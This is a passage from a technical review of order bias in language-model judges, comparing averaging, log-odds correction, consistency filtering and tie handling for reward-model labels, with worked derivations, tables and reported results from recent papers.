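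*ArenaRL*, from the Alibaba group, uses both presentation orders in reinforcement learning for agents that plan trips or carry out research. The judge scores two attempts at a task in each order, and the method adds up each attempt's scores. The attempt with the higher total advances in a tournament, and an attempt's final rank determines its reward. To seed the tournament, the judge first compares every attempt with one reference attempt. Scoring both orders is useful here because a reference that always came first would get any bonus for being shown first in every comparison and start from the wrong seed. Zhang and colleagues use scores mainly to decide winners and to break ties between attempts that are eliminated in the same round.

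Newer judges still need such precautions. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that reversing every pair in InfoBench, another of its test sets, moved the scores of two versions of the judge RM-R1-7B by 11.9 and 9.9 points.

Other methods do keep the averaged value. *UPA* (2026), which searches for better prompts and trains no model weights, has a judge compare responses on a five-point scale in both orders. It then combines the two scores into a number between 0 and 1 and treats it as a fractional preference. Qian and colleagues fit Bradley–Terry scores to averaged probabilities from a "jury" of several language models. They aim to rank texts, such as 16 machine-written summaries of the same news article, rather than train a model, but their loss has the same form as the soft-label loss in reward modelling.

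The work of Qian and colleagues also shows a limit of the symmetry argument. Averaging guarantees that the labels for i over j and for j over i add up to one, but the Bradley–Terry model also requires preferences to be consistent across pairs. Even after each pair is averaged over both orders, a judge can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. When a judge's probabilities are inconsistent in this way, the model is fitted to preference strengths that contradict one another. Qian and colleagues give this as the reason why, with individual judges, fitting to plain wins and losses sometimes ranks the texts better than fitting to the soft values.

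Their remedy is to divide each score difference by a number for each judge, which the fit estimates along with the scores. The number is large for a judge whose probabilities respond weakly or erratically to differences in quality, so it can compensate when one judge's averaged labels are closer to one half than another's. With a single judge it doesn't affect the ranking, because dividing every score difference by the same number only changes the scale.

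## The view that averaging weakens the signal

*DIAL* (Cai et al., September 2026) and *OSCAR* (Liu et al., September 2026) both accept the symmetry argument for equally good responses, but object to averaging when one response is better. If the order effect acts on the log-odds, the averaged label picks the right winner but understates the judge's preference. The error always pulls the label toward one half, so it doesn't cancel over a large dataset.

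### An advantage that multiplies the odds

The argument rests on Davidson and Beaver's order-effect model. It suits taste tests, where people may prefer a sample simply because it comes first, and sports, where the home team has an advantage. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, write it in terms of strengths. Each item has a positive strength π, and when i comes first, it beats j with probability

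P(i beats j) = γπ_i / (γπ_i + π_j)

Here γ is the advantage of coming first, which is the same for every item. The odds that i wins are γπ_i/π_j when i comes first and π_i/(γπ_j) when j comes first. Taking logarithms gives the two equations introduced earlier, logit(p1) = Δ + b and logit(p2) = Δ − b, with Δ = ln(π_i/π_j) and b = ln γ.

In the running example, Δ = 1 and b = 1.5. Without an order effect, the odds for i would be e^1, or 2.72 to 1, a probability of 0.731. Putting i first multiplies the odds by e^1.5 = 4.48, giving 12.18 to 1, or a probability of 0.924. Putting it second divides the odds by 4.48, giving 0.61 to 1, or 0.378. The mean of the judge's two probabilities is 0.651.

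An order effect could also add a fixed amount instead of multiplying. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives a reason to prefer multiplication, which is that the size of the order effect then doesn't depend on how strong the items are. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) treats this assumption of independence from strength as an important limitation of the classic models. Whether it holds for language-model judges is an empirical question, and the results below assume that it does.

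### How much of the preference survives

Cai and colleagues derive an exact formula for the averaged label. It is easiest to follow with probabilities rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so that 0 means no preference. Doubling a probability and subtracting one does this, and for a Bradley–Terry probability the result is a hyperbolic tangent: 2σ(x) − 1 = tanh(x/2). Two quantities then describe the pair and the judge:

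u = tanh(Δ/2)
D = tanh(b/2)

The first, u, is how much more often the judge would pick i than j if order had no effect. In the example it is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. The second, D, is the net first-slot preference, which is how much more often the judge picks the response shown first when both are equally good. In the example the judge picks the first with probability σ(1.5) = 0.818 and the second with probability 0.182, so D = 0.635.

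The addition rule for hyperbolic tangents gives the two readings on the new scale:

2p1 − 1 = (u + D)/(1 + uD) = 0.848
2p2 − 1 = (u − D)/(1 − uD) = −0.245

When we put these over a common denominator and average them, the terms with a single D cancel, and only D² remains:

2q − 1 = u(1 − D²)/(1 − u²D²)

Since u/2 is the distance between σ(Δ) and one half, dividing by two gives the result in its usual form:

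q − ½ = (σ(Δ) − ½) × (1 − D²)/(1 − u²D²)

The last fraction is the share of the judge's preference that remains after averaging. In the example it is 0.597/0.914 = 0.653. The judge's order-free preference is 0.231 above one half, and 65.3% of that is 0.151, so the label is 0.651.

The fraction is always positive, so q stays on the same side of one half as σ(Δ), and averaging never reverses the winner. It is below 1 whenever the judge has an order effect and the two responses differ in quality, so the preference always shrinks. It is also smallest when u is near zero, so close pairs lose the largest share of their preference. For a judge with b = 1.5, the formula gives these values:

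| Quality gap (Δ) | Probability without order effect | Averaged label | Share of preference kept | Reward gap at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.575 | 61% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.651 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.797 | 78% | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.903 | 89% | 2.23 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 95% | 3.18 |

Close pairs lose the largest share of their reward gap, but the absolute loss grows as pairs become more lopsided. That loss levels off, and with b = 1.5 it never exceeds log(cosh(b)), or about 0.86. The label moves most for middling pairs, by about 0.08 at gaps of 1 and 2.

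Because D appears only as a square, a judge that favours the second position weakens its labels as much as one that favours the first equally strongly. Squaring also means that small order effects weaken the labels very little. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, D = 0.2 and averaging preserves 96% of its preference on close pairs. At 75%, averaging preserves three quarters of the preference, and at 90%, an example that Liu and colleagues use, it preserves 36%.

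Current judges fall at both ends of this range. The next table applies the formula to the three judges in *BayesJudge*, again using the estimated coefficients as values of b.

| Judge | Order effect (b) | Share kept on the closest pairs | Averaged label when Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 99.7% | 0.731 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 92% | 0.717 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 32% | 0.586 |

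Choosing between the simple average and a correction makes little difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 the simple average gives a label of 0.586 to a preference that should get 0.731. A developer who used the two judges on different parts of a dataset would therefore give quite different labels to pairs with the same difference in quality.

### The log-odds mean

The same model supplies a remedy, because +b and −b cancel when the developer averages the two log-odds:

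½ [logit(p1) + logit(p2)] = ½ [(Δ + b) + (Δ − b)] = Δ

Cai and colleagues point out that averaging the log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the two odds. In the running example, the odds are 12.18 and 0.61, and the square root of their product is 2.72, which corresponds to a probability of 0.731.

The order effect b cancels within each pair if it has the same size in both orders, so it can differ from pair to pair.

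A developer who stores only the averaged label cannot undo the shrinkage without knowing b. A label of 0.651 could come from a judge with no order effect and a quality gap of 0.62, or from the judge in the example and a gap of 1. Storing both readings requires no extra calls to the judge and lets the developer use either method later.

### Whether the shrinkage is label noise

Averaging removes the direction of the order effect, but the label still depends on its size. We can express what remains as an amount of label noise. Suppose a developer had correct win-or-loss labels, with i winning 73.1% of the time, and then reversed each label at random with probability ε. The expected label would be

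(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ))

which lies closer to one half than σ(Δ) by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Setting this factor equal to the share of the preference that averaging keeps, and solving for ε, gives

ε = D²(1 − u²) / (2(1 − u²D²))

In the running example, ε is 0.17, so training on the averaged label is, on average, like training on labels from a judge with no order effect, with 17% of those labels reversed.

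This judge's flip rate falls as the quality gap within a pair grows, from about 20% when the gap is near zero to 11% at a gap of 2 and 2% at a gap of 4. Methods that correct for a constant rate of label noise would therefore overcorrect clear comparisons and undercorrect close ones.

The comparison with random flips holds only for the average, because flips also scatter the individual labels. A developer who samples verdicts records a 1 for some pairs and a 0 for others, which gives a standard deviation of 0.48 in this example. Querying one order at random gives a standard deviation of 0.27, and averaging both orders removes the scatter from order.

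More data reduces the scatter in the labels, but even an unlimited dataset would not bring the mean label from 0.651 to 0.731. Swap-and-average leaves that gap in place and removes only the scatter, which a large dataset would have averaged out anyway.

Whether 0.651 is an error depends on what the label should measure. This judge would pick i with probability 0.651 if a coin toss decided the order, and with probability 0.731 if order had no influence. A reward model scores each response without any order, which is a reason to prefer the second probability as its target.

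### Three responses on one scale

Averaging shrinks some quality gaps by a larger factor than others, so the averaged labels generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. The shrinkage would be simple to handle if it divided every gap by the same number.

Suppose response A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 2. If the judge has an order effect of 1.5, the averaged labels are 0.651 for A over B, 0.651 for B over C and 0.797 for A over C. These labels correspond to reward gaps of 0.62, 0.62 and 1.37. For any set of three scores, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. Here that sum is about 1.25, not 1.37, so no set of scores reproduces all three labels.

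Cai and colleagues prove that if the judge has any order effect and the comparisons include at least one such triangle, averaged labels fit a single set of scores only by coincidence. They therefore estimate the order effect and use the corrected scores in the rest of their method, instead of fitting scores to averaged probabilities.

They caution that the best fit can still be close, even though the result rules out a perfect one. In the three-response example, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when A leads B by 0.66 and B leads C by 0.66, so A leads C by 1.32. The predicted probabilities are then 0.659, 0.659 and 0.789, each within 0.01 of its label. The inconsistency between the labels is therefore a minor problem here. The larger problem is that all three fitted gaps are only about two thirds of the true ones.

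For small order effects, Cai and colleagues give an approximation that explains this. The reward gap that corresponds to the averaged label is about

Δ − (b²/2) tanh(Δ/2)

For close pairs, tanh(Δ/2) is nearly proportional to Δ, so averaging acts much like multiplying every gap by the same number, which shrinks the scale of the scores without changing the ranking of the responses. This approximation is less accurate when a dataset mixes very close pairs with very lopsided ones, because the close pairs lose a much larger share of their gap.

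### Evidence from fitted judges

Liu and colleagues study the same effect in ranking language models with several judges. Their model gives each judge a sensitivity, which measures how strongly the judge's log-odds respond to a difference in quality. They show that an order effect lowers the fitted sensitivity even if the judge distinguishes good responses from bad ones well. A low sensitivity therefore does not always mean that a judge is unreliable, though other researchers often read it that way. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, leaving order out of the model multiplies the sensitivity by 1 − D², the same share that the DIAL formula gives when u is close to zero.

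They also prove that the loss is not confined to close pairs. At any quality gap, an extra unit of quality raises the log-odds of the averaged label by less than one unit. The shortfall depends on how far apart the two readings are:

shortfall = ((p1 − p2)/2)² / (q(1 − q))

In the running example, the ratio is 0.075/0.227 = 0.33, so if response i became slightly better, the log-odds of its averaged label would rise only 67% as much as the judge's underlying preference.

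Balancing the orders still helps. Liu and colleagues prove that with unbalanced orders, leaving out a small order effect b can shift the estimated scores and sensitivities in proportion to b. With balanced orders, the error is proportional to b² instead. For close pairs it is roughly b²/4, so an order effect of 0.2 lowers the estimated sensitivity by only about 1%. The orders must be balanced for each judge and each comparison. Equal totals over the whole dataset are not enough, because one model's responses could still come first in most of its comparisons.

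In one calculation, a judge has a true sensitivity of 1 and an order effect of 1, and the better response comes first in 40% of comparisons. A fit without an order term gives a sensitivity of 0.528, compared with 0.79 from the formula for close pairs when the orders are balanced.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on real judges by reanalysing 65,208 judgments from four datasets released with an earlier ranking study. Their main experiment uses the largest dataset, with 18 judges, 45 language models and 990 questions. They first used 594 questions to estimate each judge's order effect and each model's score. They then held the scores fixed and used 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity twice, once without an order term and once with the order effect from the first step.

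Three judges had a sensitivity of zero in one of the fits, so the ratio between the two estimates was usable for the other 15. Including the order effect raised the sensitivity of 14 of them. Llama-4-Scout, which strongly favours the second position, rose from 0.36 to 0.67. On a logarithmic scale, the ratios had a correlation of 0.99 with the predicted value, 1 − D², and averaged 1.03 times that value.

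This agreement doesn't show that the order effect is a constant shift in log-odds, because both fits use the same verdicts. When the orders are roughly balanced and the quality gaps are small, the algebra of logistic regression makes the ratio of the two sensitivities come out near 1 − D² for any order effect the researchers enter, even if the judge doesn't follow the model. The 0.99 shows only that the approximation is accurate over the range of quality gaps in real data.

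A second comparison bears more directly on averaged labels. Liu and colleagues took the 22,816 judgments in which a judge had seen the same two responses in both orders, averaged each group, and fitted sensitivities to the averages. They divided these sensitivities by those from a model with an order term. A ratio of 1 would mean that averaging had not reduced sensitivity.

The median ratio among the 15 judges was 0.93, and half of them fell between 0.87 and 1.00, so averaging weakened the signal by about 7% for a typical judge. The ratio was 0.71 for gemma-3n-E4B and 0.54 for Llama-4-Scout, which lost nearly half of its sensitivity. The three judges that Liu and colleagues had to leave out have the strongest order effects, with D between 0.90 and 0.94. The formula predicts that they would keep only 12% to 19% of their sensitivity on close pairs, so the median may understate the loss for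 a judge chosen without checking its order effect.

Including an order term also lowered the log loss (cross-entropy loss) on held-out judgments by between 14% (on Chatbot Arena) and 23% (on the largest dataset). Much of this improvement has little to do with averaging, because the task was to predict a verdict in a known order. If a judge nearly always picks the first response, the order is usually enough to predict its verdict.

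The improvement was much smaller when Liu and colleagues predicted human preferences. On MT-Bench, one of the four datasets, they used the scores from the judges to predict 1,689 human votes. Adding the order term to the judges' model reduced the log loss from 0.5687 to 0.5604, or about 1.5%. It also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, where the human votes put it. They compared this model with one that ignored order, not with swap-and-average, so averaging alone might have achieved part of even this small gain.

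DIAL and OSCAR both rank language models, and OSCAR also ranks the judges. Neither trains a reward model, so their results show that averaging shrinks the preference in the labels, but not whether a reward model trained on those labels would lead to a worse language model.

### Averaging log-odds in practice

Developers who read token probabilities can compute the log-odds mean with one extra line of code, and some published methods already use it. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nokia system that makes a language model choose from a fixed list of options and reads its answer from the next-token probabilities. Because the model favours some positions in the list, the system rotates the list until every option has appeared in every position, then averages each option's log probabilities. A softmax turns the averages back into probabilities.

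With two options, this is the log-odds mean. Zhang and colleagues show that for a list of any length, the method removes the effect of position exactly, provided each position adds a fixed amount to the logit, the raw score that the softmax converts into a probability. They note that averaging the probabilities themselves doesn't have this property.

The tests used 11 models on two tasks with 20 options each. Before averaging, reversing the list changed the answer on about 33% of items in both tasks. After averaging over all rotations, it changed 14% and 18% of answers, and accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points. If each position added a fixed amount, reversal would have changed no answers after averaging, so that assumption holds only approximately.

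The two-option task, in which models had to detect prompt injections (attempts to insert unauthorized instructions into a model's input), is closer to the comparison of two responses. Averaging reduced the share of answers that changed with the order from 18% to zero, but any average that treats the two orders alike would have done the same, including the simple average of probabilities. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.3%, which could easily be chance, since it improved for only three of the seven models whose accuracy changed. This fits the order-effect model, under which the simple average and the log-odds mean always pick the same winner, so the advantage of the log-odds mean has to show up in the size of the label.

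Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) also average log-odds in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, where they rank language models without assuming that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. For one of their ranking scores, they average the log-odds over both orders for each pair of models, then find the scores whose differences come closest to those averages. They prove that if the Bradley–Terry model with an order term is true, this method recovers the Bradley–Terry scores exactly, even if the order effect varies from prompt to prompt.

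The same framework includes the Borda score, which is a model's average chance of winning against the others. Frauen and colleagues compute it by averaging win probabilities over both orders and all opponents. It is the natural score for a leaderboard that reports win rates. A Bradley–Terry score describes a difference in strength on the log-odds scale, so the averaging should be done on that scale.

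For judges that give only verdicts, where the log-odds mean is undefined, DIAL and OSCAR fit the order term to many verdicts at once. Neither paper tests this in reward modelling, but a developer could do something similar there by adding the order term b to the predicted log-odds when i comes first and subtracting it when i comes second.

Removing the order effect also doesn't make a judge's confidence correct. Averaging the log-odds recovers the probability the judge would have given without an order effect, but that probability may still be too high. Zhang and colleagues found that correcting for position and label biases reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy only slightly on one of their 20-option tasks, from 0.251 to 0.223. Dividing the log-odds by a constant fitted to a few hundred labelled examples reduced it to 0.088.

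If a judge is overconfident, the shrinkage from simple averaging could bring its labels closer to the truth. But the amount of shrinkage depends on the judge's order effect, and there is no reason to expect it to match the judge's overconfidence. A developer who wants less confident labels can average the log-odds instead, then scale the result by a constant chosen using human labels.

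## The view that conflicting pairs should be dropped or counted as ties

Averaging probabilities or log-odds assumes that both readings of a pair contain a usable preference. When the verdict reverses with the presentation order, many developers instead conclude that the judge can't tell which response is better, and they drop the pair or record a tie.

### What a reversed verdict shows

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, argue that a reversal marks a comparison the judge cannot resolve, and that a symmetric average would erase this information. Readings of 0.52 and 0.48 average to a label of 0.50, and so do readings of 0.98 and 0.02, although the judge had almost no preference either time in the first case and was almost certain both times in the second, so it was confidently wrong at least once.

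Confident reversals are common. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models choose the more relevant of two search passages, in both orders and without the option of a tie. The models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of the pairs. In about three quarters of these cases, both answers had probabilities above 0.95. Averaging them gives a label between 0.475 and 0.525, which is almost the same as a tie.

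The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were much more reliable than those from a single query. On one of the two test collections, Qwen-3-8B changed its verdict on 45% of the pairs and was right on 93% of the rest. A single query in random order would have been right on about 73% of all pairs, because it is right half the time on pairs where the verdict changes with the order.

Yu and colleagues count two passages as equally relevant when a model's preference reverses with their order. But human assessors had graded the two passages differently in every pair, and the models reversed themselves on nearly a third of the pairs that matched a top-graded passage with an irrelevant one. Reversals on such easy pairs reflect the judge's weakness rather than a close comparison, which is a reason to drop a conflicting pair instead of labelling it one half.

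### Filters in use

In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a consistency filter to make training labels for music reward models. Their judge, Qwen3-Omni, which accepts audio, compared 129,545 pairs of clips in both orders, once for musical quality and once for how well each clip followed its prompt. On musical quality, the clips that came first in the original order won 52% of comparisons in that position and 59% when moved to second. The researchers kept a label only if both orders gave the same verdict, which left 89% of the quality labels and 91% of the prompt-following labels. About 110,000 pairs passed both checks. The researchers also excluded consistent ties from training.

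In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter test to a judge that compares answers about images. They know which response should win because they construct the pairs, for example by inserting errors into one response. They keep a pair only if the judge picks the better response in both orders, then fine-tune the judge on its own reasoning for those pairs. A judge guessing at random would pass this test a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a consistency check. After four rounds, an 11-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the VL-RewardBench benchmark rose from 38% to 54%, though the filter is only one part of the procedure.

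Other researchers keep conflicting pairs but don't count them as wins or losses. Wang and colleagues ranked four language models by the research proposals the models wrote. They reported 250 of 1,200 pairs separately as order-sensitive, because the winner changed with the order or the judge called a tie in at least one order. Counting these pairs as ties left the ranking unchanged.

Saito and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as draws when they measure GPT-4's preference for long answers. GPT-4 still chose the longer answer almost every time when the difference in length was large. Counting contradictions as draws can therefore leave a bias unrelated to order largely intact.

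### What filtering does to the odds

Suppose a developer draws one verdict in each order at random, using the judge's probabilities p1 and p2, and keeps the pair only if both verdicts name the same response. Response i wins both draws with probability p1p2, and j wins both with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Under the order-effect model that Cai and colleagues use, the odds for i among the kept pairs are

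p1p2 / ((1 − p1)(1 − p2)) = e^(Δ + b) × e^(Δ − b) = e^(2Δ)

The order effect cancels exactly, as it does in the log-odds mean, but the log-odds are 2Δ instead of Δ. In the running example, i wins both draws with probability 0.349 and j with probability 0.047. The developer therefore keeps 40% of the pairs of draws, and i wins 88% of the pairs kept, although the judge would prefer i only 73% of the time without an order effect.

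The doubling comes from requiring agreement, not from swapping the order. Even a judge with no order effect would favour i in 88% of the kept draws if it had to give the same answer twice. If the label only needs to identify the better response, 88% is an improvement on 73%. But it is too high as a measure of how strongly the judge prefers i, and a reward model trained on the kept labels would learn a gap of 2 instead of 1.

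Because every gap doubles, the labels still fit a single set of scores. Three responses with true gaps of 1, 1 and 2 would get gaps of 2, 2 and 4, which still add up, whereas the gaps implied by averaged labels generally don't.

The calculation requires random, independent draws and an order effect of the same size in both orders. Many developers instead record whichever verdict the judge gives the higher probability. Each order then has a fixed verdict, and a pair is kept only if its quality gap is larger than the order effect. The running example would always be dropped. *BayesJudge* estimates an order effect of about 2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With an effect of that size, the filter would remove every pair on which the judge's preference without an order effect is weaker than 91%. The remaining labels would be plain wins and losses.

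Even repeated runs may vary little. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on 80 prompts without changing the presentation order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 76% to 82% of items, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on about 93%. When verdicts are this stable, the filter behaves much like a fixed threshold.

### Which pairs the filter removes

With random draws, the share of pairs that the filter keeps is

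cosh(Δ) / (cosh(Δ) + cosh(b)), where cosh(x) = (e^x + e^(−x))/2

This share is smallest when the two responses are equally good. The table shows it for a judge with b = 1.5 and for one with no order effect.

| Quality gap (Δ) | Kept, b = 1.5 | Kept, b = 0 | i preferred without order effect | i wins among kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 53% | 62% | 73% |
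| 1 | 40% | 61% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 62% | 79% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 81% | 91% | 95% | 99.8% |

If a dataset contained equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 0.5 and 3, the easy pairs would make up 71% of what the first judge's filter kept.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured this selection effect on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in reading ease and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. For Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller judge, the figures were 9% and 46%.

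Brocai and Becker also defend losing close pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the size of the quality gap, so errors on close pairs have little effect on it. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings of the texts matched the teachers' about equally well. This defence is weaker when most pairs are close, as they may be when both responses come from the same model. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

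A consistent verdict can still be wrong. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. The 31-billion-parameter judge reversed its verdict on 16.6% of the pairs with the closest ratings and 2.6% of those with the widest gap. On the closest pairs, its consistent verdicts agreed with the human ratings only 57% of the time. The smaller judge, with about 4 billion parameters, reversed its verdict on 35.1% of the closest pairs and 22.7% of the widest. The researchers attribute this to its limited capacity.

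### Ties, soft averages and dropped pairs

When verdicts are drawn at random, counting conflicts as ties gives the same expected label as simple averaging. In the running example, the label is 1 with probability 0.349, 0 with probability 0.047 and one half with probability 0.604, so its mean is 0.651, the same as the averaged label. The two are equal for any p1 and p2, and because the loss is linear in the label, both methods lead to the same reward gap. Counting conflicts as ties therefore shrinks preferences just as averaging does, and it also adds noise.

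The next table gives the reward gap that each treatment produces in the example, where the true gap is 1.

| Treatment of a conflict | Verdicts drawn at random | Likelier verdict recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 2 | no label |
| Label it one half | 0.62 | 0 |
| Keep the soft average | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Dropping overstates the preference or loses the pair, while the other treatments understate the preference. Wang and colleagues' results show how much the choice between dropping and tying can change the estimated preference. GPT-5.2's proposals beat Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 90 pairs and lost on 38, and the other 72 were order-sensitive. If the order-sensitive pairs are dropped, GPT-5.2 wins 70% of the time, a gap of 0.86 in log-odds. If they count as ties, it wins 63%, a gap of 0.53. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker opponent, only 16 of 200 pairs were order-sensitive, but dropping them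 gives a gap of 3.81 and counting them as ties gives 2.75.

The soft average has an advantage over both alternatives when the two readings of a conflicting pair differ in strength. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that preferred the first reply in both orders on 75.8% of pairs. A consistency filter would discard all of these pairs. Yet while the order effect was large, averaging the two readings identified the human-preferred reply more often than using a single reading with the replies in random order. The more confident reading must therefore have tended to be right on the conflicting pairs.

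A reward model can also learn little if too many of its labels are one half. In their work on ordinal feedback, Liu and colleagues argue against discarding ties, but they found that training only on ties makes the model's scores collapse toward a constant.

A developer can instead treat a tie as a separate outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) does this with two statistical models, Rao–Kupper and Davidson. The resulting loss widens the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards when one wins and narrows it when they tie.

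The Davidson model fits randomly drawn verdicts exactly. It makes the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie proportional to e^s, 1 and νe^(s/2), where s is the score difference and ν controls how common ties are. Under the order-effect model, two independent verdicts, one in each order, give the same proportions with conflicts counted as ties, s = 2Δ and ν = 2cosh(b). If the order effect is the same for every pair, a developer could fit the Davidson model to all the data, including the conflicts, and halve the score differences to recover Δ.

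### Evidence from training

No published experiment seems to have trained models on both filtered and averaged labels from the same judge, so the evidence is indirect. Ma and colleagues trained a music reward model only on filtered labels. It agreed with human judgments of musical quality on 70.8% of test pairs, compared with 60.4% for the judge that supplied the labels. There was no matching model trained on unfiltered labels, so it is unclear how much the filter helped. The reward model was also overconfident on human data. Doubled log-odds could cause this, though Ma and colleagues attribute it to differences between the two datasets.

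De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used ties in reinforcement learning. The smaller Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers to each moral dilemma and judged all 28 pairs in both orders. The researchers scored reversals as ties so that evenly matched answers still contributed to training, and they report no run that handled reversals differently. After training, the model reversed itself on 38.5% of pairs of human-written arguments, up from 29.9%.

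Experiments with other filters give mixed results. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier labels the pairs, and removing its less confident labels shrank the dataset faster than it improved accuracy. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each human annotator is and reports better-aligned models. Its method raised the share of ties in one dataset from 12% to 29%. The inconsistency in that study came from disagreement among people, not from presentation order.

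Filtering can leave another bias in the data, as Qian (2026) shows in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*. Qian had the judge compare 382 pairs of short Chinese texts in both orders and kept the 307 with consistent verdicts. A small language model trained on 89 of these pairs with direct preference optimization won 83% of the judge's blind comparisons with the starting model, with ties counted as half. Training on 240 pairs reduced the model's responses to a median of 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter text in 68% of the kept pairs. A preference for brevity that stays the same in both orders is part of Δ, so with randomly drawn verdicts, filtering would double its effect on the log-odds too.

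## The view that a random order or a better judge is enough

Averaging, correcting the log-odds and filtering conflicts all require judging every pair twice. Judging each pair once, in random order, halves the number of judge calls. The expected loss is the same as with the averaged label because the loss is linear in the label. Alternatively, a developer could look for a judge whose preferences hardly depend on order, so that a second judgment would add almost nothing.

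### What a random order achieves

A random order pulls preferences toward one half exactly as averaging does, but it balances the two positions only approximately. Suppose a judge with an order effect of 1.5 compares two equally good language models 100 times. Each model comes first 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If one comes first 55 times, the reward model learns a false gap of 0.13 in its favour. With 10,000 comparisons, an imbalance of one standard deviation produces a gap of only 0.013. The developer can remove this error without adding comparisons by putting each model first in exactly half of them. Liu and colleagues' result for balanced orders implies that the developer should make this split separately for every pair of models.

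The saving depends on keeping the labels soft. If the developer binarises them, the averaged label for the running example is always a win for i, but the label from a single reading is a win or a loss depending on the coin toss.

### The labelling budget

Suppose a developer can make 2N judge calls. They can have the judge compare N pairs in both orders and average the results, or compare 2N pairs once each in a random order. Both plans have the same expected gradient, so the better plan is the one whose mean gradient varies less.

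Take one parameter of the reward model, and let x be the rate at which the reward gap changes with that parameter. A pair with an averaged label contributes the gradient (σ(Δr) − q)x. A single reading in random order is q + d or q − d, where d = (p1 − p2)/2, so it adds −dx or +dx to the gradient with equal chance. This extra term has a mean of zero and doesn't depend on the rest of the gradient, so the variances add:

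variance with one reading = B + O

B = the variance of (σ(Δr) − q)x between pairs
O = the mean of d²x² over all pairs

With 2N calls, a judge can label either N pairs in both orders or 2N pairs in one random order each. The variance of the mean gradient is B/N in the first case and (B + O)/(2N) in the second, where B is the variance between pairs and O is the variance due to order. Labelling more pairs is therefore better when O is smaller than B. The same condition holds for a judge that gives only randomly drawn verdicts, because the noise from drawing them depends only on the number of calls.

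In the running example, d² is ((0.924 − 0.378)/2)² = 0.075. Whether that is large depends on how much the pairs differ from one another. Suppose every pair contrasts a response that cites its sources with one that doesn't. The judge finds the citing response better by 3 in half of the pairs and worse by 1 in the other half, for reasons that the reward model can't detect. With x equal to 1 for every pair, the two plans compare as follows:

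| Order effect (b) | Between-pair part | Order part | Variance × N, averaging N pairs | Variance × N, reading 2N pairs once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.058 |
| 1.5 | 0.077 | 0.041 | 0.077 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.073 |

The plans break even at an order effect of about 1.9. A stronger order effect favours averaging because it widens the gap between the two readings. It also pulls the averaged labels closer together, which reduces the between-pair part.

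If a judge's verdicts are nearly certain and don't vary between runs, then as a rule of thumb, reading new pairs once is better at the start of training when the judge reverses itself on fewer than half of them. At that point the reward model predicts one half for every pair. If x is about the same size across pairs, a pair whose verdict reverses with the order adds ¼ to the order part, and any other pair adds ¼ to the between-pair part. As the reward model learns to predict the labels, the between-pair part shrinks and the threshold falls below half.

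The calculation so far leaves out the cost of writing prompts and generating responses for new pairs. If a new pair costs as much as c judge calls, single readings are better only when O/B is below 1/(c + 1). With c = 2, the threshold for reversed verdicts falls from one half to one quarter, and averaging becomes the better plan in the second row of the table. If the developer has a fixed set of pairs, a second reading always reduces the variance, and the developer only has to decide whether the reduction is worth the money. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.06 for two queries, a second reading of their 92,000 summary comparisons would have cost about $2,800.

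A small pilot can show whether to judge each pair in both orders or label new pairs instead. Running the judge on a few hundred pairs in both orders gives d and q for each pair, which is enough to estimate the order part and the spread of the averaged labels. New pairs also have an advantage that gradient variance doesn't measure, since they cover prompts and kinds of response that the reward model would otherwise not be trained on.

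### Tests of random orders

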